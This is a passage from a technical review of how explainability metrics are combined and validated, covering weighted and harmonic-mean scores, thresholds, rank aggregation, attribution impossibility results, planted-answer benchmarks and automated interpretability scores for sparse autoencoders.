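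Weighted sums can also keep a balanced model from ranking first, whatever the weights. Suppose three models have ratings for faithfulness and simplicity of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). If faithfulness has weight *w* and simplicity has weight 1 − *w*, their totals are *w*, 1 − *w* and 0.45. Either *w* or 1 − *w* is always at least 0.5, so the balanced model never has the highest total. This is worse than the reversal that reweighting caused in Novack's scorecard, because here the lender can't get the balanced model by adjusting the weights. The balanced model ranks first under the harmonic mean, since the other two models score 0.

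### A harmonic mean for heat maps

Poppi and colleagues proposed a harmonic mean in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021). Class activation maps are heat maps of the image regions that a neural network relied on. According to *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (2023), Poppi and colleagues had shown that people could easily manipulate the usual metrics for these maps to get high results. They therefore combined three measures into one, called ADCC:

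ADCC = 3 / (1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop))

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the three parts. Average Drop is the model's loss of confidence when it is given only the highlighted parts of the image. Complexity is the amount of highlighting. Coherency is the correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, between the original heat map and a new one made from the masked image.

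A map that highlights the whole image masks none of it, so it gets a perfect Average Drop of 0 even though it explains nothing. Its complexity is 1, the worst possible value. If its coherency were perfect, an ordinary average would give it (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67, but ADCC gives it 0.

A formula for combining metrics can keep a good score on one from hiding a bad score on another, but it can't correct a score that is itself misleading. The protection fails if one trick earns good scores on several metrics at once. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) reports naive maps that do well on both Complexity and Average Drop. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) objects more broadly that ADCC has the same limitations as the metrics it combines.

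A harmonic mean also reduces compensation without eliminating it. If A keeps its three perfect ratings, it overtakes B once its faithfulness passes about 0.37, far below B's 0.7. The harmonic mean is also very sensitive to small errors near zero. Raising A's faithfulness from 0.05 to 0.10 lifts its harmonic mean from 0.17 to 0.31, but its ordinary average by only 0.0125. With few test cases, the ranking of two bad models could therefore be mostly noise.

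The harmonic mean also needs scores with a meaningful zero. If an assessor rescales a correlation from [−1, 1] to [0, 1], two unrelated heat maps get 0.5, so a complete lack of agreement enters the mean as a middling score.

### The price of a threshold

Lonkar recommends setting limits on the critical errors first and using the combined score only to rank the systems that pass. The lender might require, for example, that no more than 5% of refused applicants receive an explanation that omits the main reason, which would exclude model A regardless of its simplicity.

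Someone has to choose the limit, and a model with 4.9% bad explanations passes while one with 5.1% fails. Showing that a model meets the limit also takes a lot of testing. If a fraction *p* of explanations are bad, a random sample of *n* contains no bad ones with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is no higher than a limit η, an assessor who finds no bad explanations must have checked at least

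*n* = log 0.05 / log(1 − η)

This comes to 59 explanations for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A single bad explanation raises the number needed, as does having several limits. If the lender has four limits and wants 95% confidence in all of them together, a simple correction raises the 59 explanations to 86. Lonkar adds that similar cases, such as invoices from one supplier, don't count as independent evidence.

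Lonkar says that if no system passes, the buyer should not automate the task and must not relax the limit after seeing the results. His paper is theoretical and doesn't test how often real systems would meet such limits.

### Combining by rank

Ranks are useful when criteria have different units, because nobody has to decide how much stability is worth 0.1 of fidelity. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) uses ranks to merge explanations of a single prediction from LIME, SHAP and Anchor. Anchor looks for conditions under which the prediction stays the same.

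Chatterjee and colleagues combine three explanation methods, each of which ranks the features by importance. They score the rankings on complexity, faithfulness and stability, and use the results to weight the methods. A feature's combined score is the weighted sum of 1/rank². Suppose SHAP has a weight of 0.4 and the other two methods have 0.3 each. If SHAP ranks debt first and late payments second, and the other two reverse that order, debt scores 0.4 + 0.6/4 = 0.55 and late payments score 0.4/4 + 0.6 = 0.70. The merged explanation therefore ranks late payments first.

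To check that their rank-based metrics still measured the same things as the originals, they computed both for 300 explanations on each of three credit datasets:

| Metric | German data | Taiwan data | PAKDD2010 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Faithfulness | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Stability | −0.70 | −0.86 | −0.60 |

The figures are rank correlations. Those for stability are negative because lower is better on the original metric. Most are fairly strong, but the two versions of complexity correlate at only 0.56, so they would often rank explanations differently. The correlations also measure only agreement with the older metrics, whose own validity is in question.

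The complexity metric has a stranger property. For *d* features with ranks *R*, it is

(Σ 1/*R*ᵢ) × log(*d* + 1) × (1 + 0.5 × the standard deviation of *R*)

If there are no ties, the ranks are always 1 to *d* in some order, so the formula gives every explanation the same complexity. An explanation in which one feature has 99% of the importance gets the same complexity as one in which the importance is spread almost evenly.

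The rule for merging the rankings also affected the results. On the German data, the merged explanation ranked 1.4 out of four on average for complexity when Chatterjee and colleagues used the weighted sum. It ranked last every time when they used a Condorcet method, which compares features in pairs. Each result comes from five cases, and the gap in complexity can only reflect how many ties each rule leaves.

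### Should predictive accuracy count?

The formula also depends on what goes into it. Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, define interpretability as a weighted sum of three parts, each normally between 0 and 1:

- Predictivity: 1 − (the model's error)/(the error of a simple baseline, such as always predicting the average).
- Stability: train the algorithm on two independent samples, then divide twice the number of rules that appear in both rule sets by the total number of rules in the two sets. Margot and Luta group numerical values into bins first, because two runs would almost never choose exactly the same income as a cut-off.
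- Simplicity: the number of conditions in the shortest rule set under comparison, divided by the number in this one.

Simplicity is therefore relative. Margot and Luta state that the total score makes sense only within the set of algorithms compared. In an invented example with equal weights, adding a third algorithm reverses the order of the other two:

| Conditions | Predictivity | Stability | Score with two algorithms | Score with three |
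|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | – | 0.43 |

The added model ranks last, but because it has just two conditions, including it shrinks the simplicity gap between the other models from 0.5 to 0.1. A vendor with a complicated model could therefore benefit from adding a trivial model to the comparison.

Margot and Luta include predictivity because they think accuracy ensures confidence in the model and its truthfulness. A loan officer does learn little about who repays from a readable model that predicts badly, but she can follow ten conditions equally well whether or not they predict repayment. With equal weights, two rule sets that differ only in predictivity, 0.9 against 0.6, differ by 0.1 in "interpretability", so a lender that already compares accuracy separately would be counting it twice.

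A score that includes accuracy also can't be used to study how accuracy and interpretability are related. Even if the three parts were uncorrelated and had equal variance, the equally weighted total would have a correlation of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with predictivity, the accuracy part, so accurate models would tend to look more interpretable because of the formula.

### Size as evidence for a trade-off

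A score that counts size against a model can create the opposite impression. *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Atrey, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) compared models that predict star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews. Twenty experts rated each model from 1 to 5 for simplicity, transparency and explainability, where 5 is the least interpretable. The score is a weighted sum of four terms. Each of the three average ratings, divided by the highest for any model, has a weight of 0.2, and the number of parameters, divided by the largest model's, has a weight of 0.4. A higher score means a less interpretable model.

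The table shows the two sources of each score, recalculated from the ratings and the formula. Four published scores are slightly higher than the values the formula gives.

| Model | Parameters | From experts | From size | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Logistic regression | 3 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Naive Bayes | 15 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Support vector machine | 20,131 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
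| Neural network | 67,845 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| BERT | 183.7 million | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, is so much bigger than the other models that size adds almost nothing to their scores. The experts scored BERT only 0.06 above the neural network, and the size term adds another 0.40 to that gap. Size has the largest weight of any criterion, but it does little except separate BERT from the other models.

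The smaller counts look wrong as well. A logistic regression that uses word counts as inputs needs at least one weight per word, yet the table lists it with three parameters. The neural network's count is exactly what its published layers would have with only two inputs.

For models built from several components, Atrey and colleagues added up the components' scores. Logistic regression with BERT's output as an extra input got 0.22 for the logistic regression, 1.00 for BERT and 0.50 for the method that turns words into numbers, for a total of 1.72. They plotted accuracy against these totals and concluded that accuracy generally improves as interpretability falls, though with many exceptions.

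This is weak evidence for a trade-off. Large models often predict better because they can represent more patterns, so a score that includes size will often rise with accuracy even if size doesn't affect how well people understand a model. BERT also had an advantage unrelated to interpretability because its developers had fine-tuned it on product reviews, whereas VADER, which uses a fixed word list and rules, was designed for social media.

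Models trained on the same reviews with the same word representation differed much less in accuracy. Averaged over the four product categories, logistic regression was right 50.5% of the time and the neural network 50.8%. Adding BERT's output raised logistic regression to 55.4% but left the neural network at about 50%, even though the neural network with BERT has one of the worst interpretability scores. Testing the trade-off properly would require a measure of interpretability that includes neither accuracy nor size, such as how well people predict the model's outputs.

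### Four parts that move together

*A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) scores models that hospitals could use to make predictions from patient records. Its interpretability score has four parts: how clearly the model identifies the important features, how transparent its structure is, whether similar patients get similar explanations, and how accurate the explanations of individual predictions are. In a case study on iron deficiency, these parts have weights of 5, 4, 5 and 5.

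Each part could in principle have its own test, but Lotfian Delouee and colleagues ran none and inferred the ratings from published descriptions. Every part starts at 10, and a model without "explainability tools" loses one point on each of the four. No other property affects the ratings. The weights add up to 19, so a model scores either 19 × 10 = 190 or 19 × 9 = 171, and the four parts together show only whether it has such tools. With any other weights, a model without them would still get 90% of the maximum.

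The interpretability score is one of six that make up a model's total. Of the eight models in the case study, only SAINT gets the full 190, based on a claim in its own paper. It still comes sixth, with 948 points against 966 for the two leaders:

| | Leaders | SAINT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 171 | 190 | +19 |
| Scalability | 110 | 81 | −29 |
| Generalizability | 190 | 186 | −4 |
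| Data efficiency | 180 | 176 | −4 |
| Privacy and fairness | 315 | 315 | 0 |

Lotfian Delouee and colleagues call interpretability one of their highest priorities for this task and scalability the lowest. But scalability scores vary by 29 points across the eight models and interpretability scores by only 19, so scalability has more influence on the ranking. Stated weights can mislead a buyer who doesn't also check how much the scores on each criterion vary.

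To their credit, they say plainly that a 10 means only that they identified no limitation. They also publish the rules, so anyone can trace a score to its source and see that the four parts are really one.

### An impossibility theorem for attributions

Many scores rest on feature attributions, which give each feature a share of a prediction, as SHAP does. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on what such shares can tell a user about how the model would respond to a change. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

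- Completeness: the shares add up to the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data.
- Linearity: if the model simply adds up a separate curve for each feature, a feature's share depends only on its own curve.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the input.

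Suppose an applicant earns 30,000 and the baseline is someone who earns 50,000. Three models predict the probability of repayment from income alone, and all three are straight lines between the points in the table:

| Model | At 30,000 | At 35,000 | At 50,000 | Share for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Flat at first | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Dipping | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.20 |

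Completeness forces the share to be 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 under all three models. Yet a small raise would improve the applicant's prediction under one model, leave it unchanged under another and worsen it under the third. Conversely, if the rising model kept its values up to 35,000 but gave 0.20 at 50,000, the share would become +0.20, although a small raise would help her just as much as before.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's problem as a choice between two hypotheses, such as whether the prediction rises or falls with income near this applicant. A user who ignores the attribution and says "falls" with probability *p* is right with probability 1 − *p* if it rises and *p* if it falls, and these add up to 1. They prove that no way of reading the attribution can guarantee a higher sum across all models in the class. In the example, any rule must give the same answer for the rising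 and dipping models, so it can't do well on both.

The result assumes that the feature varies continuously around the applicant's value and that some of the baseline lies outside the region she is asking about. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere. Reasonably large neural networks meet this condition, but linear models do not, because they have the same slope everywhere.

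This rules out some common readings of SHAP values. A positive share doesn't imply that increasing the feature will raise the output, and a share of zero doesn't imply that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that the methods can also fail on average, both in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets. This partly answers the objection that a guarantee over all possible models is too much to ask, since a lender has only one. But a user who knows more about the model can do better. For example, if the developer has forced the prediction never to fall as income rises, the dipping model is impossible.

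The theorem raises a problem for scores that average the faithfulness of explanations. In all three models, a deletion test on income gives a change of exactly −0.20, which equals the income share. If the models had other features whose effects added up, each explanation would get a faithfulness correlation of 1, even though the applicant couldn't learn from it whether a raise would help. This is because the test measures how the output differs from the baseline, while she is asking about the effect of a small change in income.

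Scores that test the advice on the model, such as LEAF's prescriptivity, avoid this problem. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what the user needs to know and then querying the model many times. The lender could run the applicant's file at incomes of 31,000, 32,000 and so on. This is simple for one feature, but the number of queries grows quickly when several change together. The theorem also doesn't apply to the model's gradient, which correctly gives the effect of a tiny change but can be wrong for larger ones.

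### The case against a single leaderboard

*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) argues against ranking systems by any single score for explanations. An explanation's quality depends on who reads it and why, so a heat map that helps a developer may be useless to a customer. Quality also has dimensions that can vary independently. If we replace a system with one that gives the same answers for different reasons, but keep the old explanation, it will be just as convincing but no longer faithful. The paper also cites an experiment in which people rated one of two decision aids as more helpful but performed better with the other.

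Their case study is HotpotQA, a public leaderboard for systems that answer questions from Wikipedia and select the sentences that support the answer. The leaderboard scores the selected sentences against a list chosen by people, using F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of selected sentences that are on the list) and recall (the share of the list that the system selected). It ranks systems by a joint F1 that also takes the answer into account.

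In one example, a system is asked how large the desert around the town of Ghanzi is. It answers correctly and selects two sentences. One correctly places Ghanzi in the Kalahari, but the other is irrelevant, and the sentence that gives the desert's area is missing. Precision and recall are both 1/2, so F1 is 0.5. A system that selected the sentence with the area instead of the one about Ghanzi's location would also get 0.5. An alternative score, LocA, measures how much of the answer lies inside the selected sentences. It would be 0 for the first system if neither of its sentences contained the area, and above 0 for the second.

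Schuff and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate explanations from ten real systems on the leaderboard and five artificial ones, such as a system that gave correct answers with random sentences. The leaderboard's scores correlated poorly with the ratings. They also became less informative the more developers used them, an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once people aim for it. Schuff and colleagues call this initial evidence. They studied how good explanations seem to readers and set faithfulness aside, so a persuasive but false explanation could do well in their ratings.

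Their alternative is a leaderboard that shows the Pareto front. A system is on the front if no other system is at least as good on every criterion and better on one. Models A and B are on it, because A scores higher on three criteria and B scores higher on faithfulness. A model that scores 0.6 on every criterion is not on the front, because B scores higher on all of them. Nobody has to choose weights to draw the front, and readers can still see A's zero.

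But keeping only the models on the front may eliminate very few. If ten models had random, unrelated ratings, about three of them would be on the front with two criteria, five with three criteria and seven with four. Anyone could also get a model onto the front by making it the best on one criterion, even if it was terrible on all the others.

### Documenting the score

Gipiškis and Kurasova propose an evaluation card rather than a new formula. Researchers fill it in when they introduce a metric for explanations, stating which property the metric is meant to measure, the assumptions behind it, how they validated it and where it is known to fail. Two less usual entries cover how a method could score well without improving the property, and which metric should take priority when two conflict.

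One completed card covers a deletion test on images, which removes the most highlighted regions step by step and records how fast the model's confidence falls. A method could score well by highlighting regions whose removal makes the picture look unnatural, because this could lower the model's confidence even if those regions had played no part in its original decision. The test can also fail when features are correlated, because the model may rely on a similar feature that is still visible.

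The card is for individual metrics, but its entry on gaming would be just as useful for combined scores. For Margot and Luta's score, the entry would list adding a trivial algorithm to the comparison. For the hospital framework, it would note that one documented explanation tool raises all four parts of the interpretability score. Filling in a card doesn't make a metric valid, and Gipiškis and Kurasova describe theirs as a minimal standard that doesn't resolve disagreements about what explanations should achieve.

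### Choosing one model anyway

A buyer who has read a Pareto chart and a stack of cards still has to choose a model. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues argue that people making this choice need a single ranking that reflects all their priorities, because a hospital can't install one model for privacy and another for speed. They add that a published formula makes the choice auditable. This is a reasonable reply to Schuff and colleagues, because a lender that refuses to set weights still trades one quality against another when it chooses a model, and nobody can check how it did so.

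Unlike the lender, regulators often only have to approve or reject each model, so they need minimum standards rather than a ranking. But a public body that has to pick one model for its own use is in the same position as the lender.

The lender can also make its choice depend less on the weights. It could reject models that fail a minimum standard for faithfulness, drop those that another model beats on every criterion, and then work out which weights would change the winner. Suppose this leaves B, with 0.7 throughout, and a model C with 0.9 for simplicity, 0.8 for stability, 0.8 for accessibility and 0.6 for faithfulness. If the first three criteria have equal weights, C wins unless faithfulness gets more than 57% of the total weight. The managers then only have to agree on whether faithfulness should get more than 57%.

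## Computer tests of the scores

Debating how much weight faithfulness should get is of little use if the faithfulness score doesn't measure faithfulness. Researchers can partly check whether a score measures what it should on a computer, without recruiting participants. They can test whether different metrics for the same quality agree, whether explanations recover an answer planted in the data, and whether scores drop when there is nothing to find.

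### Agreement between metrics

Dembinsky and colleagues, whose review was published in final form in January 2026, classify their 41 groups of metrics by seven qualities: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. Researchers don't agree on the list of qualities. Of the 30 earlier reviews they compare, some use three and others use twelve. Dembinsky and colleagues write that the field lacks both standard evaluation procedures and a consensus on which metrics are appropriate.

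Vendors have many metrics to choose from. Suppose two credit models have equally faithful explanations, and the vendor of one compares them on six independent faithfulness metrics. If each metric is equally likely to favor either model, the vendor's model has a 98% chance of winning on at least one, and the vendor can advertise that result. The choice of metric would matter much less if all six ranked explanations in the same order.

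In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tested how far metrics agree for models that process documents. They used eight datasets and four models, covering three tasks: sorting documents by type, labelling words on forms and receipts, and answering questions about a page. Two of the models used only text, one used text and layout, and one used text, layout and the page image. They applied 13 explanation methods and scored them on 17 metrics, nine of them for faithfulness. They then calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when two metrics put the methods in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

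| Faithfulness metric | Correlation with the other faithfulness metrics |
|---|---|
| Two areas based on perturbation curves, sufficiency, faithfulness estimate, faithfulness correlation | Strong among these five |
| Sensitivity-N | About 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Monotonicity correlation | Weak, and only with faithfulness estimate |
| Monotonicity | None |
| Infidelity | None |

The last two results arose because monotonicity and infidelity barely varied, and a metric that barely varies can't correlate with anything. Monotonicity is 1 if the prediction keeps moving in the same direction as features change in order of importance, and 0 otherwise. With 1% of the features changing at a time, there are about 100 steps. Even if each step independently had a 95% chance of going the right way, an explanation would score 1 only 0.6% of the time. In practice the metric was usually 0. Infidelity gave nearly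 identical scores to almost all the methods. The results are therefore not evidence that the two metrics measure some other quality, but neither metric was useful for comparing methods here, and Saifullah and colleagues call both unsuitable in this setting.

Sensitivity-N is more informative. Random error lowers correlations, but two metrics of the same thing, each with a reliability of 0.9, should still correlate at about 0.9. A correlation of 0.6 would require reliabilities of around 0.6. Sensitivity-N seems less noisy than that, because it ranked the methods very similarly whether it removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the features. It probably measures something partly different from the other metrics, so the metrics can't all be pure measures of faithfulness.

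Metrics for complexity also disagreed, although complexity seems easier to define. Three metrics that use only the explanation's weights correlated with one another at about 0.54 to 0.66. A fourth, which also runs the model on altered inputs, had almost no correlation with them. Reasonable definitions of complexity can conflict. For example, an explanation with weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 is simpler than one with weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 if complexity means how evenly the weights are spread, but more complex if it means how many features have a nonzero weight.

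The five faithfulness metrics that agreed might have done so because they share an error. All five change features and measure the effect on the model, and they used the same groups of features and the same replacement values. If those replacements produced unnatural documents, all five could be wrong in the same way. Saifullah and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing the replacements that disturbed the models least, but a replacement might also disturb a model less because it leaves some of the information in place.

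The set-up may also favour certain methods. Occlusion, which Saifullah and colleagues judged the most faithful method overall, replaces part of the document and records how much the prediction changes. Deletion tests use the same replacements in much the same way, so they partly score Occlusion by its own procedure. LIME had a similar advantage on local fidelity in LEAF.

Methods that scored well also gave conflicting accounts of what a model relied on. Saifullah and colleagues examined the 10% of inputs ranked most important when the model that used page images sorted scanned documents. According to the model's attention weights, up to 80% of these inputs were parts of the image, while Integrated Gradients pointed mainly to the text. Both methods were among the four best for faithfulness.

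The lender wants to know which of two models has better explanations, but the study measured whether metrics agree on which explanation method is best. Metrics that agree on the best method could still disagree on which model has better explanations.

### Planted answers

Explanations of a black-box model are hard to check because nobody knows the correct one. Researchers can get around this by adding known patterns to the data. *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* (Reynolds and Pan, 2025) did this with neural networks that predict height from more than half a million genetic variants, using data from about 300,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British health database.

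Each person has zero, one or two copies of the rarer form of a variant. Reynolds and Pan added 400 artificial variants and generated them so that they correlated weakly with the participants' real heights. There were 100 of each kind:

- Additive: each copy goes with the same change in height.
- Dominant: one copy goes with the full change, and a second adds nothing.
- Recessive: only people with two copies differ in height.
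- Interacting: the variants come in 50 pairs, and height depends on the combination but hardly at all on either variant alone.

They then ranked all the variants by their average importance in the explanations. Recall is the share of planted variants that reach the top of the ranking. A random ranking would have a recall of about 0.01 for the top 1%.

| Method | Additive | Dominant | Recessive | Interacting |
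|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients, smoothed | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Standard test of one variant at a time | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Saliency uses the slope of the model's output with respect to each input. Smoothing averages the explanations for several noisy copies of an input. Gradient SHAP and DeepLIFT gave almost the same results as Integrated Gradients.

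Every method found all the additive variants, but none found more than about a fifth of the interacting ones. Overall recall therefore depends on the mix of variants the researchers plant. For Saliency it is about 0.59 with equal numbers of each kind, but a vendor could get 1.00 by planting only additive variants.

Smoothing probably makes a difference because of the baseline. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average slope by the distance from the baseline, which here was the most common genotype, so anyone with that genotype adds zero to the variant's importance. Only 10% to 14% of people carried a given planted dominant variant, so most participants added nothing to its average. The noise used in smoothing gives everyone a small difference from the baseline.

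Low recall doesn't always mean the explanation is wrong, because the network may not have learned the patterns planted in the data. If it never learned that two variants interact, a faithful explanation should leave the interaction out, which would lower its recall. Comparing methods on the same network is safer. The smoothed method found 24% of the recessive variants, far more than chance, so the network must have used at least some of them, and the unsmoothed method missed them. Tan and colleagues avoided the problem by testing their surrogates on a simple score whose weights they already knew.

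Reynolds and Pan estimated precision with decoys. They copied every real variant, shuffled the copies among participants to break any link with height, and trained a new network on the real variants and decoys together. Any decoy near the top of the ranking is a false alarm, and they assumed that there were as many useless real variants there as decoys:

precision = 1 − (decoys in the top group)/(real variants in the top group)

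For Saliency, precision in the top 1% was 0.92, which implies that about 900 of the 11,700 variants there were decoys. For unsmoothed Integrated Gradients it was 0.77. These figures concern association with height rather than influence on it. A variant with no effect of its own can get a high weight because people tend to inherit it together with a neighbouring variant that has one. A shuffled decoy can't get a high weight this way. Reynolds and Pan note that more elaborate decoys could account for correlations between variants, but would need more computing power.

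They measured consistency by training ten networks from different random starting points. For each variant, they divided the standard deviation of its importance by its average importance. The median ratio was between 0.38 and 0.46, depending on the method, so a variant with an average importance of 10 typically varied by about 4. Some of this variation may be accurate, because the networks may rely on different variants.

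Finally, they scored each method by the geometric mean of its recall, precision and consistency, and Saliency came first. Recalculated from their tables, its score is about 0.66, against 0.64 for smoothed Integrated Gradients. The smoothed method is still the better choice for finding recessive variants, because it found 24% of them and Saliency found 15%. Consistency is also scaled by the median of the methods compared, so adding a method can change the other methods' scores, as with Margot and Luta's simplicity measure.

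A lender could run a similar test by adding an artificial column that is correlated with late repayment only among self-employed applicants, and checking whether the explanations detect it. But the lender can plant only patterns it has thought of. The planted variants were also easier to isolate than most real inputs, because Reynolds and Pan generated them from height and random noise, without the close neighbours that real variants have. An unexpected stand-in for ethnicity, spread over postcode, employer and shopping habits, would be much harder to find. Even a method that recovers every planted variant produces a list of 5,530 variants that someone has to interpret.

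### Automated scores for parts of language models

Some scores concern the parts of a model instead of its outputs. When a language model processes a text, each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. A single number in this list often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that approximates the list *x* as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands:

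*x* ≈ Σ *z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ + a constant

Each direction *d*ⱼ belongs to one unit, and *z*ⱼ is how active that unit is. The encoder computes the activities, most of which are zero, and the decoder stores the directions. Researchers hope that each unit will correspond to one concept, such as legal terminology.

There are far too many units for people to describe by hand, so language models do it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical procedure:

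1. Choose 200 units at random and collect up to 15 passages that activate each unit most strongly.
2. Give these passages to a language model, here GPT-4o-mini, which writes a short description such as "sentiment terms".
3. Take 100 other passages, half of which activate the unit.
4. Give the description and the passages to a second copy of the language model, which predicts which passages activate the unit.

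The score is the share of correct predictions. For *M* passages, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, a paper from 2025, writes it as

score = (1/*M*) Σ **1**[*ŷ*ₘ = *y*ₘ]

where *y*ₘ is 1 if passage *m* activates the unit and 0 if it doesn't, *ŷ*ₘ is the prediction, and the bracket counts 1 for each match. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) takes this score from SAEBench, a benchmark suite for sparse autoencoders, which publishes it as the "Automated Interpretability Score". It is a kind of forward simulation in which a language model takes the place of the person. Guessing gives 0.5 when half the passages activate the unit.

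Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that a unit's interpretability is difficult to separate from the process of writing and testing its description. If a unit responds to all legal language but its description mentions only courts, wrong predictions for passages about contracts will lower the score, even though the unit is easy to understand. A better language model could raise the score without any change to the unit.

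### Language models with random parameters

High scores can mislead too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested the scores on language models that had learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced the trained parameters with random numbers of the same average size and spread, and in another they used the parameters from before training.

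They also included a control with almost nothing to find. They kept the trained parameters but replaced the input for every token with fresh random numbers, so that two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common.

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on each version and scored 100 units from each one. In their main test, they gave a language model the description of a unit and passages with certain tokens marked, and it judged whether these were the tokens that activated the unit. The control scored close to chance, but in the largest model the scores for trained and random parameters overlapped. The scores separated more clearly in the small models, and they note that an earlier study of one-layer models also found that such scores distinguished trained models from random ones.

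A random network can have interpretable units because its parameters are fixed, so it treats each token consistently. Every occurrence of "bank" starts as the same list of numbers, and later layers preserve some of that pattern. The autoencoder can then find a unit that responds to "bank", and the description "the word *bank*" predicts its activity almost perfectly. The description is true and the unit is easy to interpret, but the unit doesn't reflect anything the model learned.

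Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score doesn't show that researchers have found anything the model learned. They accept that a random network still performs a basic kind of computation, which the autoencoder may represent faithfully. They also don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

Heap and colleagues found that another simple measure, the entropy of each unit's activity over different tokens, did separate trained models from random ones. A unit that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if units there represent more abstract ideas. In random models it was usually lower and didn't rise in this way. But the control had high entropy throughout, because its units responded to no token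 in particular. High entropy is therefore a sign of abstraction only when the description also predicts the unit's activity.

Other researchers mostly accepted the results but disputed how much they mean. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter summarised replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others as saying that the findings were valid but partly due to the scoring procedure. This objection supports sparse autoencoders more than it supports the scores. If the procedure gives high marks to units that respond to single words, a high average may mean only that there are many such units.

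Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that language is different because its concepts appear rarely and correspond to particular words, so some of the structure is already in the text. A chess concept such as a fork doesn't correspond to any one symbol in the record of a game.

### Autoencoders with random parts

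Korznikov and colleagues randomized part of the autoencoder rather than the language model. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a trained model from Google, and compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions. One had a frozen decoder, so its directions stayed random. Another had a frozen encoder, so which passages would activate each unit was largely fixed before training. In the third "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

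The soft-frozen version had an average automated score of 0.88 (0.87 in the paper's abstract), almost as high as the fully trained autoencoder's 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high score isn't enough to show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

The conclusion may be right, but this comparison is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The automated score depends on when a unit is active, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen version has a fully trained encoder. Its directions also aren't very random. A direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with something learned in training. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

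The frozen encoder is a fairer test of the automated score, and its units scored much lower, with only about 30% above 0.7. The score therefore does fall when the part it depends on is random, although a substantial minority of units still looked interpretable.

The other measures fell by different amounts. The fully trained autoencoder reproduced 85% of the variance in the activations, compared with 79% for the soft-frozen version, 60% with a frozen encoder and 58% with a frozen decoder. Another test changes units to edit a fact, for example so that the language model gives Japan as Paris's country but still gives French as its language. The fully trained version scored about 0.73, and the versions with a frozen encoder or a frozen decoder scored around 0.6.

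In a test called sparse probing, the evaluator looks for the single unit that best indicates a given concept, such as positive sentiment. Accuracy was 0.70 for the trained autoencoder, 0.70 with a frozen decoder and 0.65 with a frozen encoder, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues explain that with tens of thousands of units to choose from, almost any concept will match some unit by chance.

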